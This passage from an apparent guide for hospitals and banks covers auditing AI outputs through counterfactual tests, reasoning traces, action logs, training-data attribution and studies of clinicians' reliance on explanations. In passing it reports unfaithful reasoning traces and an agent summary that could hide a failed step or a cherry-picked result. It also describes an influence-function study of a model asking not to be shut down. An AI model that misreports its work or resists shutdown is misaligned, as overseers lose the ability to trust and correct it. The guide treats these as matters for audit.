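The researchers built a system called VERDICT to meet them. A language model translates the trial's requirements and the patient's record into logical conditions, and marks each patient fact as observed, filled in by a policy, or unresolved. A program called a solver then checks whether the requirements and the patient's facts can all be true together. If they can, the patient is eligible. Otherwise, the solver finds the smallest set of patient facts that would have to change. For example, if a trial requires kidney function of at least 30 and a patient who meets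 every other condition has 25, the solver would identify kidney function as the reason. A language model then puts the result into words.

To test whether stated reasons mattered, the researchers took patients whom a system had rejected and had a language model edit each record so that the stated reasons no longer applied. Another model discarded faulty edits. They then ran the system again and calculated the flip rate:

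flip rate = decisions that changed to "eligible" / valid edited cases

One clinician checked a sample of the edits, and the researchers used the clinician's verdicts to correct the rates. The results below are for systems that used GPT-4.1.

| System | Flip rate | Corrected rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| VERDICT | 84.3% | 80.9% (56.0–95.0) |
| Language model that assesses each criterion in turn | 65.0% | 72.7% (65.0–82.3) |
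| Language model with a single prompt | 48.9% | 51.4% (39.8–67.9) |
| The same, asked to list what would reverse the decision | 57.7% | 55.8% (44.1–66.9) |
| ZSPM, an earlier matching system | 26.6% | 24.1% (17.4–29.7) |

The single-prompt system kept rejecting about half of the patients even after the reasons it gave no longer applied. Asking it directly what would reverse its decision helped only a little. A loan officer who asks a chatbot the same question should therefore test the answer before relying on it.

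VERDICT's lead is less certain than it looks. The clinician accepted only 7 of the 15 VERDICT edits sampled, compared with 86 of 103 for the other systems, and VERDICT's corrected interval overlaps that of the next best system. Once the facts are in logical form, its flip rate is 100 percent by design, so the shortfall comes from rewriting the records and translating them into that form again. The patient records were synthetic, and nobody tested whether eligible patients became ineligible when their facts changed.

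The clinician also compared VERDICT's written rationales with those of two other systems, without knowing which system had written which. In 16 comparisons with ZSPM, the clinician preferred VERDICT's rationale in 13 and called 3 ties. In 16 comparisons with the single-prompt system, the clinician preferred VERDICT's rationale in 11, called 2 ties and preferred the other system's in 3. But one person's preference for an explanation is poor evidence that the decision is right. In four of the ZSPM comparisons, only ZSPM's decision matched the reference answer, yet the clinician preferred VERDICT's rationale in three and called the fourth a tie. VERDICT may not have been wrong in all four, because the reference answers came from a panel of language models, and the clinician had at first disagreed with the panel on 15 of the 32 cases used in the two comparisons.

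VERDICT's developers acknowledge this danger. Their solver's formal proof may impress reviewers enough that they check the extracted facts less carefully, even though the proof covers only the logic and not the translation of the record. In a second test, the developers examined 59 decisions that differed from the official answers and traced 31 of them to how the software had filled in missing information, so the list of assumptions is a good place to start an audit.

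### Reading long traces

Traces can be too long to read during a working day. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a small reasoning model that averaged more than 15,000 tokens per maths question. The paper's tool, ReTrace, divides a trace from DeepSeek-R1 into lines and uses a second language model to sort them into four phases: defining the problem, finding a first solution, checking it, and giving the final answer. The reader sees a summary of each phase and can click through to the original lines.

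Eighteen people, 11 of them from computer science and engineering, used two versions of ReTrace and the plain text to examine a model's traces for a sum, a short reading exercise and a logic puzzle. They summarized the model's strategy, estimated how much of the trace was checking, and judged whether the answer was correct. They also rated their confidence and effort.

The median score for the strategy summaries was 1.5 out of 2 with either version of ReTrace and 1 with the plain text. Participants' estimates of the share spent on checking were typically off by 0.3 percentage points with ReTrace and 14.6 with the plain text, but ReTrace displayed that share on the screen. Participants found the work easier with ReTrace but were not significantly faster.

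ReTrace did not help participants judge the answers. With the plain text, 17 of 18 correctly judged whether the answer was right, compared with 17 and 16 with ReTrace. The questions were so easy that scores had little room to improve. The study therefore measured how well people understood a trace, not whether they could catch a mistake in a hard case. Felder and colleagues also do not claim that the traces describe what happened inside the model.

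For a professional, ReTrace's most useful feature may be the link from each summary to the original lines, because the second model can misread a trace and readers couldn't tell without the link.

### What an action log adds

An AI agent searches, opens files and uses other programs. Its trace may include a plan to open the 2025 annual report, but only the action log shows whether it did. The software that runs the agent's tools should write this log automatically, and the agent should not be able to edit it. A list of actions that the agent writes afterwards is generated text, so it may not match what the agent did.

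Here is what a log might contain for the investment note that gave revenue growth as 9.5 percent:

| Time | Action | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Search filings | "revenue 2025 2024" | 6 passages |
| 10:02:19 | Open page | 2025 annual report, page 3 | Revenue 451 |
| 10:02:26 | Open page | 2025 annual report, page 58 | Error: page did not load |
| 10:02:33 | Open page | 2024 annual report, page 3 | Revenue 412 |
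| 10:02:41 | Calculate | (451 − 412) / 412 | 9.5% |

Page 58 has the restated revenue of $405 million. The agent failed to open it, took the old figure from the previous year's report and carried on. An analyst can find the cause of the error in the third row without knowing anything about the model.

Besides the instructions, model version and output that any system's log should hold, a reviewer needs the following to reconstruct an agent's work:

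- the user's request and the versions of the tools;
- every action in order, with its time, its exact input and, if several agents worked together, which one took it;
- the full result of each action, including a saved copy of any page or record it opened;
- errors, repeated attempts and actions that someone or something blocked;
- every file changed, message sent and approval given by a person;
- any changes that someone made to the final output.

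The log can show that the agent opened a page but not that the page affected the answer, and it doesn't record the agent's reasons. The model's written reasoning may suggest a reason, which the reviewer can then test by changing a fact.

Full logs are long, so vendors often provide a summary. For the log above, it might be "Reviewed the 2024 and 2025 annual reports and calculated revenue growth." Most readers would assume the agent had read what it needed, because the summary leaves out the failed page. "Reviewed" could also mean anything from reading one page to reading two whole reports.

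A summary can also hide an agent's choices. If an agent calculated growth under four definitions and reported the highest result, a summary that lists only the final calculation would not show that the agent had chosen among four results. A reviewer can guard against this by searching the full log for errors and repeated calculations, and by reading the entries behind any important claim. She can't do these checks if the vendor supplies only the summary.

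### How much weight to give a trace

Traces are worth reading mainly because they often expose mistakes. One system compared with VERDICT judged a 10-year-old boy with symptoms of sleep apnoea ineligible for a trial, although the reference answer was that he qualified. Its rationale gave his age as the deciding factor, because the trial's criteria did not specifically include children. Anyone who works on trials could question that reasoning in seconds, but they could not have done so from the word "ineligible" alone. *Monitoring Monitorability* (OpenAI, 2025) reported that models checking other models for misbehaviour also did better with the traces than with only the actions and answers.

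However, a trace may omit the influences an auditor most wants to find. Suppose 20 percent of a system's recommendations depend on an improper cue, and the cue appears in the trace in 25 percent of those cases, the rate Chen and colleagues found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Suppose also that it never appears in the traces of other recommendations. Of 100 recommendations, 5 have traces that include the cue. Of the other 95, 15 still depend on it, so finding no mention of the cue in a trace lowers the chance that the recommendation depends on it only from 20 percent to about 16 percent (15 / 95).

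A bad trace is therefore much stronger evidence against a recommendation than a good trace is for it. If the trace for the woman with heart failure treats a four-year-old scan as current, the physician has reason to reject the recommendation whether or not the trace is faithful, because the written argument doesn't support it. Even if the trace is flawless, the physician still has to check the scan and the guideline.

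## Tracing an answer to the data a model was trained on

An action log covers only what a system did while answering. If a bank's AI assistant states a lending policy without opening any document, the log has no source passage for an auditor to check. Unless the policy was in the instructions or the question, the statement came from the model's weights, and tracing it further means connecting it to the training data.

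Tracing an answer to training data is harder than finding a source for it. A retrieval system keeps a list of the passages it fetched, but a trained model contains no record of which document changed which weight. The training program takes a batch of text, slightly adjusts billions of weights so that the model predicts that text better, and moves on to the next batch, so each weight ends up reflecting a huge number of documents. Asking the model where it learned something doesn't help, because its reply is only more generated text.

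Finding where a statement came from also doesn't show that it is supported, since the source might be an old forum post that no physician would cite.

### Searching the training text with OLMoTrace

OLMoTrace builds the index that training lacks. It comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit that publishes the full training data of its OLMo language models. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe five steps:

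1. **Matching.** The software finds every stretch of the answer that occurs word for word in the training text. It keeps only the longest version of each match and does not let a match run past the end of a sentence.
2. **Filtering.** It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each match. Three tokens with frequencies of 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 give 1 in 10 billion. A low result means that the match is long, contains rare words, or both. The software keeps the lowest results, up to one match for every 20 tokens in the answer.
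3. **Fetching.** For each match, it retrieves up to ten training documents that contain it. If there are more than ten, it picks ten at random.
4. **Merging.** It joins overlapping matches and combines extracts from the same document.
5. **Ranking.** It orders the documents by BM25, a standard search-engine score based on shared words, using both the question and the answer as the search terms. Stronger colours mark the more relevant documents.

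The user sees highlights in the answer and a panel of documents beside it. Clicking a highlight narrows the panel to documents that contain those words, so the user doesn't need to write code.

One of the models was trained on a corpus of 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. To search it quickly, Ai2 sorted every position in the text alphabetically by the words that follow it. The search took an average of 4.46 seconds on 98 real conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens.

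The documents are often only loosely related to the answer. Liu and colleagues had a person rate them from 0 (a different topic) to 3 (a direct match). The top document averaged 1.90 and the top five averaged 1.43. The researchers then adjusted the system using ratings from GPT-4o. In the final version, GPT-4o's ratings averaged 1.82 for the top document and 1.50 for the top five, and it rated 55 percent of the top five documents as relevant.

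OLMoTrace has helped explain at least one error. According to Ai2's *Going beyond open data*, a 13-billion-parameter OLMo model gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2023, although its main training data ended in December 2022. OLMoTrace found the false date in examples from a later stage of training. Ai2 then removed such dates from the equivalent data for its 32-billion-parameter model. This was a sensible repair, but proving that the examples caused the error would have required retraining the 13-billion-parameter model without them.

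### What a match misses

Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matching documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it. Suppose an assistant writes "subject to credit approval and verification of income". Thousands of training documents may contain that phrase, so deleting the ten on the screen would probably not change the answer. The model might also have produced the phrase by combining other texts. If a matching document is wrong, the match shows only that someone else made the same false statement.

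The search misses paraphrases. If the training text contains "applicants must supply three years of returns" and the assistant writes "we need your tax returns for the past 36 months", the meaning is the same but there is no long match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* tested a similar problem in 2026 by renaming variables in computer code and comparing OLMoTrace with the paper's own search method. OLMoTrace did better on fragments of 7 tokens, but on fragments longer than 15 tokens its score for ranking the true source near the top was 30 to 45 percentage points lower, because each new name broke up the match.

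The words that match training text may not be the ones an auditor cares about. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on an OLMo model's moral judgements. Of the matching tokens, 86 percent were in the model's written reasoning, 12 percent in its explanation and about 1 percent in the decision. We should expect a small share for the decision because decisions are short, but it leaves little there for the tool to trace.

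### Influence functions

Influence functions address cause more directly. They estimate how an answer would change if the developer removed one training example, or gave it more weight, and trained the model again. Koh and Liang's *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) brought the method from statistics into modern machine learning. In outline, the influence of a training example z is

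I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The symbols have these meanings:

- θ is the list of the model's trained weights.
- f(θ) is a measure of the output, such as the logarithm of the probability of the answer. ∇f(θ) lists how fast it changes with each weight, and ᵀ turns that list on its side for the multiplication.
- L(z, θ) is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts z. ∇L(z, θ) lists how fast the loss changes with each weight.
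- H, the Hessian, is a table of how sharply the average loss over the training data curves as the weights change. H⁻¹ is its inverse.

With N training examples, removing z changes f by about −I(z)/N, and adding a second copy changes it by about +I(z)/N.

For example, suppose a bank uses a one-weight model that predicts the loss on a defaulted loan as the average of three past losses, $2,000, $4,000 and $9,000. In thousands of dollars, the trained weight is θ = 5. Let L(z, θ) = ½(θ − z)², where z is a past loss. For the loan with the $9,000 loss, the derivative is 5 − 9 = −4, and H = 1. If f is the prediction itself, ∇f = 1 and the influence is −1 × 1 × (−4) = 4. The formula therefore estimates that removing this loan would lower the prediction by 4/3, to about $3,670. Retraining on the other two loans gives $3,000. The estimate is poor because removing one of three loans is a large change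 to the data. With 1,000 loans, the estimated and true changes would differ by only 0.1 percent.

The calculation becomes enormous for a language model. H has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with 8 billion weights it would have 64 billion billion entries. The calculation also requires ∇L for every training example being checked.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters, using an approximation of H called EK-FAC. The researchers could search only a fraction of the training text. One test traced an answer in which an assistant asked not to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages shared words such as "continue" with the answer but were on unrelated subjects. For the largest model, the most influential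 passage was one that a search for matching words would have missed, a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer pleads with its crew to stay.

They also found that influence was usually spread over many passages, so an auditor may find that no single document is responsible for an answer.

### Tests of accuracy

The formula relies on assumptions that don't hold for language models. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) points out that the formula requires a loss with a single lowest point, and developers usually stop training a language model before it reaches any low point. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that the formula's results for neural networks have poorly matched the results of actual retraining. They checked their own estimates against a related quantity that stays close to the trained weights, so the check doesn't show what removing an example would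 do.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested influence functions by retraining. They trained one model with the sentences that contained a fact, such as Paris being the capital of France, or a grammatical pattern, and another without them. They kept the questions that only the first model got right, then checked whether influence functions could find the removed sentences.

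In tests of one grammatical pattern, up to 86 percent of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained that pattern. For facts, the best result was 35 percent with one collection of texts and 26 percent with Wikipedia. For reflexive pronouns such as "himself", ordinary BM25 search scored 100 percent, while influence functions scored at most 30 percent.

In the Wikipedia model, 66 percent of the top sentences for a fact mentioned only one of its two names, such as Paris without France, and 19 percent mentioned both. Some of the sentences with only one name may still have influenced the model, since mentions of a single name can also shape an answer. The models were small, and the researchers trained each only once. Even so, an auditor who receives ten "influential" sentences about a policy should expect many of them not to state it.

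### Methods that scale further

Newer methods reduce the computation needed for each question by doing most of it in advance. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) stores a compressed version of ∇L for every training example and compares each new answer with the stored versions. On a small model, EK-FAC took 20 hours to process 487 queries, while LoRIF took less than five minutes with somewhat lower accuracy.

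The researchers also ran LoRIF on a model with 70 billion parameters and 3.8 million examples from fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a general model to particular tasks. In its most accurate setting for this model, LoRIF needed about 1.4 terabytes of storage and processed 1,000 answers in 14 minutes.

Fast estimates can still be inaccurate. In a small test with 1,024 training examples, Li and colleagues removed 50 examples one at a time and retrained the model after each removal. LoRIF's ranking had a correlation of 0.40 with the true effects, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites other studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effect of removing or reweighting data.

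*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes another method. Engineers train one copy of the model to make an answer slightly more likely and another copy to make it slightly less likely, then rank training examples by how much their loss differs between the two copies.

Influence estimates may be more useful for tracing answers to kinds of text than to single documents. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes a study of Olmo 3 by two outside researchers, who sampled 5.68 million of the model's 1.26 billion training documents. Literature had the strongest connection with the model's answers about social situations. When the researchers made the model "unlearn" the most influential literary documents, its score on those questions fell further than when it unlearned random literary ones. This result supports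 the influence ranking, but it doesn't identify the origin of any one answer.

### Steerling-8B and built-in attribution

Some developers try to build attribution into the model. Guide Labs released Steerling-8B in February 2026 and claims that any token can be traced to the input, to concepts people understand and to the training data (Guide Labs, *Steerling-8B*, 2026). *Alignment Without Retraining* (Guide Labs, 2026) demonstrates this on harmful answers, naming the concepts and documents behind them and then suppressing the concepts. In June, the company opened Clarity, a platform built on the model, to invited users (Plant and Guo, *Introducing Clarity*, 2026).

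These are the developer's own accounts, and outsiders cannot easily check the most relevant claim because the documentation for Guide Labs' public software describes it as a lighter version that does not directly support training data attribution, and refers interested users to the company. A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable even if those concepts don't cause its decisions. A convincing test would be to remove the documents that Steerling-8B identifies as sources, retrain it and compare the answers, as Sindlinger and colleagues did with their models.

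### What a hospital or bank can do with a closed model

Searching a model's training data requires access to that data, and influence functions also require the model's weights. A hospital or bank that rents a closed model has neither. Most models with downloadable weights still come without their training data, as Willison (2025) notes in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*.

A dataset summary can still rule out some sources. If the training data ends in December 2025, it cannot include a guideline published in March 2026. But a summary that lists "public web pages" cannot show whether the hospital's old website was among them.

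The contract can provide more. The organisation can ask the vendor to:

- state whether it fine-tuned the model on documents from this customer or from others;
- keep a dated copy of every fine-tuning file, with the source of each example;
- keep the original model available for comparison;
- search the fine-tuning data for a given phrase on request;
- retrain without disputed examples and share the results.

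Attribution is most feasible for the organisation's own fine-tuning data. Staff can search a few thousand examples in a spreadsheet, and the vendor can fine-tune the model again without some of them. If the developer offers fine-tuning as a service, the bank can run this second fine-tuning itself without seeing the weights. Retraining measures the effect of the removed examples directly, so the bank doesn't need to estimate it with influence functions.

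### The withdrawn policy

Suppose a bank used to ask self-employed applicants for three years of tax returns, but withdrew that policy in March and now asks for two. In June, a loan officer gets the answer "three years" from the bank's AI assistant. The assistant retrieves documents from the bank's policy library, and the vendor fine-tuned its model on 6,000 old help-desk answers.

A compliance officer saves the answer and opens the log. The instructions don't mention tax returns, and the retrieved passage is the current policy, which has the two-year rule. The model therefore gave the wrong rule even though the right one was in its input. She then writes one fixed question, and the vendor runs it ten times in each of several setups, starting a new session each time.

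| Setup | Answers with the old policy |
|---|---|
| Normal system | 9 of 10 |
| Fine-tuned model, retrieval off | 9 of 10 |
| Original model, retrieval off | 0 of 10 |

The error occurs even without retrieval, and the original model doesn't make it, which points to fine-tuning. The officer searches the 6,000 fine-tuning examples for "three years" and finds 14 that state the old rule. She then reads the other answers about tax returns and finds five more that express it as "36 months" or "your last three returns".

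The vendor fine-tunes the original model again without those 19 examples, and the old policy appears in 1 of 10 answers. As a control, it fine-tunes another copy, this time removing 19 unrelated examples instead, and the old policy appears in 9 of 10 answers. The 19 old answers were therefore the main cause. The bank can replace them with answers based on the current policy and repeat the test with retrieval on.

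Other results would lead elsewhere:

| Finding | Likely origin | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The log contains the old policy, and the error disappears with retrieval off | Retrieval | Remove the old file and any copies from the library |
| The original model also gives the old policy with retrieval off | General training, or a guess | Put the current policy in the instructions and test again |
| The log contains the old policy, and the error continues with retrieval off | Probably retrieval and the weights together | Correct the library, then compare with the original model |

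If the original model gives the old policy, the officer can ask the same question about an invented bank. If the answer is again three years, the model is probably repeating a common lending rule rather than something it learned about this bank. The bank cannot remove that rule from a closed model, and the vendor may not be able to either.

If the vendor refuses access to the original model, the officer can still have the vendor switch retrieval off to see whether the answer comes from retrieved documents or from the model's weights. She can't tell from this test whether the model learned the old rule in fine-tuning or in general training, but finding the rule 19 times in the fine-tuning files would be reason enough to remove it and test again.

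## Whether explanations and source links improve people's decisions

The compliance officer could trace the old tax-return rule because she already knew that "three years" was wrong. A loan officer who hasn't heard about the change has no reason to investigate. An explanation or link beside the answer might prompt him to look further, or it might reassure him. Researchers can test this by giving people wrong outputs and counting how many they accept.

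### Liking, trusting, catching errors and deciding better

A study can measure whether people like a tool, trust its output, catch its errors, or make better decisions with it. Good results on one of these measures don't guarantee good results on the others. The clinicians who praised the click-to-inspect interface never had to catch an error with it. The physicians who wanted to keep using their heart-failure summaries were neither significantly faster nor more accurate with them.

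Trust should rise only when the system is right. A physician who accepts every recommendation trusts the system more than one who rejects the bad ones, but her patients are worse off. Studies therefore have to include wrong outputs. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the advice was correct. In such a study, an explanation that made people accept everything would look like a complete success.

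In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 US adults answer hard factual questions with help from a fictional language model called Theta. They varied whether Theta's answer was right and whether it came with an explanation, source links or both, and measured several outcomes separately.

| | Answer only | With explanation | With links | With both |
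|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of Theta's justification when it was wrong (1–7) | 2.81 | 5.51 | 3.90 | 5.44 |
| Confidence in own final answer when Theta was wrong (1–7) | 4.92 | 5.47 | 5.43 | 5.61 |
| Gave the same answer as Theta when it was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Gave the same answer as Theta when it was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Source links increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. But links also made people more confident when Theta was wrong, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link answered correctly 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent for those who had links but didn't open them.

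The participants were members of the public, and the links mostly led to accurate, relevant pages. The researchers had also chosen questions that most people get wrong without help, which helps explain why so many participants agreed with Theta's wrong answers.

### Heat maps and deliberately biased models

In December 2023, the medical journal JAMA published a large test of explanations with clinicians, by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took an online survey between April 2022 and January 2023. They reviewed the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

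The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a model's predictions with explanations, which were heat maps laid over the X-rays, and 231 to see the predictions alone. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, six with the model's predictions and one with advice from an imaginary colleague.

Some of the models were reasonably accurate, and the researchers had trained others to be biased. One biased model gave anyone aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, its heat maps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, well away from the lungs. Jabbour expected clinicians to notice this and ignore the predictions.

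| What the clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Accurate model | 75.9% | +2.9 points |
| Accurate model with heat map | 77.4% | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | 63.9% | −9.1 points |

The heat maps restored only about a fifth of the accuracy that clinicians lost with the biased models, and AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that this improvement was not statistically significant. Clinicians lost accuracy mostly by diagnosing conditions that the patients did not have.

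The participants were younger than average for their profession, and answering an online survey is unlike working on a hospital ward. Healthcare Dive reported that nearly 67 percent of them did not know AI models could be systematically biased, so training might have helped. The researchers also suggested that a description in words might work better than a heat map. A statement such as "The model relied mainly on the patient's age" would be much harder to overlook than a patch of colour on the spine.

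Heat maps may add little even when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent when they saw a model's predictions. It was 88.5 percent when they also saw heat maps, but this further increase was not significant.

Experience gives some protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

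### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of source links with 46 physicians who work in dermatology. The system they used, CORA, searches guidelines and a textbook, then answers with citations. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They answered each question alone first, then saw CORA's answer and the cited passages. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own.

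Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. Across 736 decisions, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones, a net gain of 87 correct answers, or 11.8 percentage points.

The average hides how physicians responded to good and bad advice. Two measures separate these responses, using only cases where the physician and the system disagree and one of them is right:

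- **Relative AI reliance:** when the physician is wrong and the system is right, the share of cases in which the physician switches to the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance:** when the physician is right and the system is wrong, the share in which the physician keeps the right answer.

Both should be close to 100 percent. In this study both were about 64 percent, but they varied greatly with the physicians' ratings of the citations.

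| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA's answer | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to CORA's right answer | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
| Kept own right answer when CORA was wrong | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

Unlike most of Kim and colleagues' participants, these physicians had to look at the sources, because they rated every passage. Getting people to open links is therefore not enough. Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage can be about the right disease and the right drug without containing the fact needed to answer the question. They argue that citing such a passage may be more dangerous than citing nothing.

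The second row of the table covers only 48 decisions. The direction of causation is also uncertain, since a physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have rated its citations more generously. Because no group saw answers without citations, the study can't show how much of the gain came from the citations or from thinking about the question a second time.

### Written reasoning in radiology

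In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 101 US radiologists into four groups and gave everyone the same 20 cases. One group worked without AI. The other three saw, respectively, GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, and one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

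| Format | Gain over no AI | Followed GPT-4 when its diagnosis was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25.0–30.6% |
| Ranked list of five | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63.3–80.0% for the first diagnosis |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

The researchers conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists notice GPT-4's errors. The last column supports this only in comparison with the list, because radiologists who saw the diagnosis alone resisted wrong advice about equally well. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (16 of 20 cases) than when it gave the diagnosis alone (15) or a list (13, counting only the first diagnosis). Among cases where GPT-4 was either right in every format or wrong in every format, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was not significant. A different analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's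 correctness still favoured step-by-step reasoning.

The evidence suggests that a hospital could reasonably ask for written reasoning but shouldn't count on it to expose mistakes. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, language models' suggestions helped less experienced physicians but made no difference to specialists. Biased output greatly reduced the benefit, and adding step-by-step reasoning did not restore it. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians agree more often with the diagnoses, even though the explanations contained errors.

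### Loan decisions and audits

The evidence from finance is thinner. Experiments on loan recommendations have often used online participants, who don't have a loan officer's training or responsibility.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) used a sound design to measure overreliance. Participants decided on 12 loan applications with recommendations that were right for eight and wrong for four. Two of the wrong recommendations were to approve a bad loan, and two were to reject a good one. Some participants also saw the expected financial result of each choice. In this pilot, seeing this information made people follow the recommendations more, especially the wrong ones.

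Participants in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* first judged each loan applicant without AI help, then saw the AI's advice and an explanation and could change their decision. They relied too heavily on the AI whether they used a dashboard or a conversational assistant, and more so when a large language model ran the conversation. Another loan experiment, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), paid a bonus for correct decisions to raise the stakes, but this is very different from having to justify a refusal to an applicant.

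Professionals may also trust AI too little. In a 2022 experiment by Benjamin Commerford and colleagues, auditors received evidence that contradicted a client's estimates. They proposed smaller corrections when the evidence came from their firm's AI system than when it came from a human specialist. The experiment didn't vary how the advice was explained, so it can't show whether a better explanation would have reduced the difference.

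A bank can't assume that its loan officers would behave like either group. It could run a small version of the 12-application test with its own staff, using old loans whose outcomes it knows.

### Why people accept wrong advice

People often treat an explanation as a sign of competence without examining it. In a study by Kim and colleagues, participants distrusted one-sentence answers from the AI system Theta, and some wrote that links made an answer more credible. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which even randomly chosen citations increased trust.

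The format of advice can also narrow what people consider. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so radiologists may stop looking for others.

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in 2023 that people also weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they expect to gain. In their experiments, people solved mazes with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the answer much easier than solving the maze unaided. Explanations helped less when the maze was easy or when the explanation was as hard to follow as the maze.

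For a loan officer, a check is worthwhile when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, d is the chance that the check exposes the error, L is the cost of a wrong decision and c is the cost of checking. Suppose 5 percent of recommendations are wrong, a check exposes 60 percent of those, and each wrong decision costs the bank $2,000. The check is then worth 0.05 × 0.60 × $2,000 = $60. If it takes half an hour of staff time worth $20, the bank should want it done. But the officer with a queue of applicants bears the cost of the half hour and sees little of the $60, so he may quite sensibly skip it.

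A good explanation reduces c or raises d. A link to the relevant line of a bank statement does both, but a link to the whole statement may do neither. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its output gets harder to verify.

Time pressure raises c further, because time spent checking is taken from other patients or applicants. Kim and colleagues cite psychological research showing that superficial features of an explanation influence people more when they have little time or knowledge of the subject. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study had no time limit, so the study's results may be too optimistic for a busy department.

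### Having the person judge first

Seeing advice before forming an opinion can pull a person's judgement towards that advice, an effect known as anchoring. One possible remedy is to have people record their own answer first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomized trial with 70 US physicians.

In one group, 27 physicians used a customized GPT-4 from the start of each case. In the other, 43 physicians first wrote their own assessment with ordinary resources such as medical databases. They then pasted it into the AI along with the case, read a comparison of their opinion with the AI's, and kept or revised their answers.

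| | AI first | Physician first |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |
| AI's list included all three of the physicians' initial diagnoses | 3% of sampled cases | 48% of sampled cases |

Both groups did better than the 75 percent that physicians had scored before consulting the AI. The groups did not differ significantly in overall score or time. But the physician-first group scored 8.9 percentage points lower on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that most affect a patient.

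The last row suggests one reason. The model seems to have repeated much of what the physician had written, even though the researchers had instructed it to analyze each case independently before considering the physician's answer. A second opinion that repeats the first adds little information and may give false reassurance. A hospital can avoid this by running the model on the case alone and giving the physician's answer only to the software that compares the two.

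Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer also leaves a record of what the AI changed. In the physician-first group, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, and the 12 declines would have gone unnoticed without the physicians' initial answers.

The comparison between the two opinions may have helped more than the order in which they were given. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes an earlier trial in which physicians with an ordinary language model scored 76 percent and those without one scored 74 percent. Everett and colleagues used the same cases and scoring and found much larger gains, though more of their participants had used AI before.

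The main reason to have people judge first is to help them resist wrong advice, but the trial measured overall scores, not how well each group did this. Chanda and colleagues' physicians also answered first, yet they still gave up their answer in 17 of the 48 cases where they were right and CORA was wrong.

### Validation or explanation

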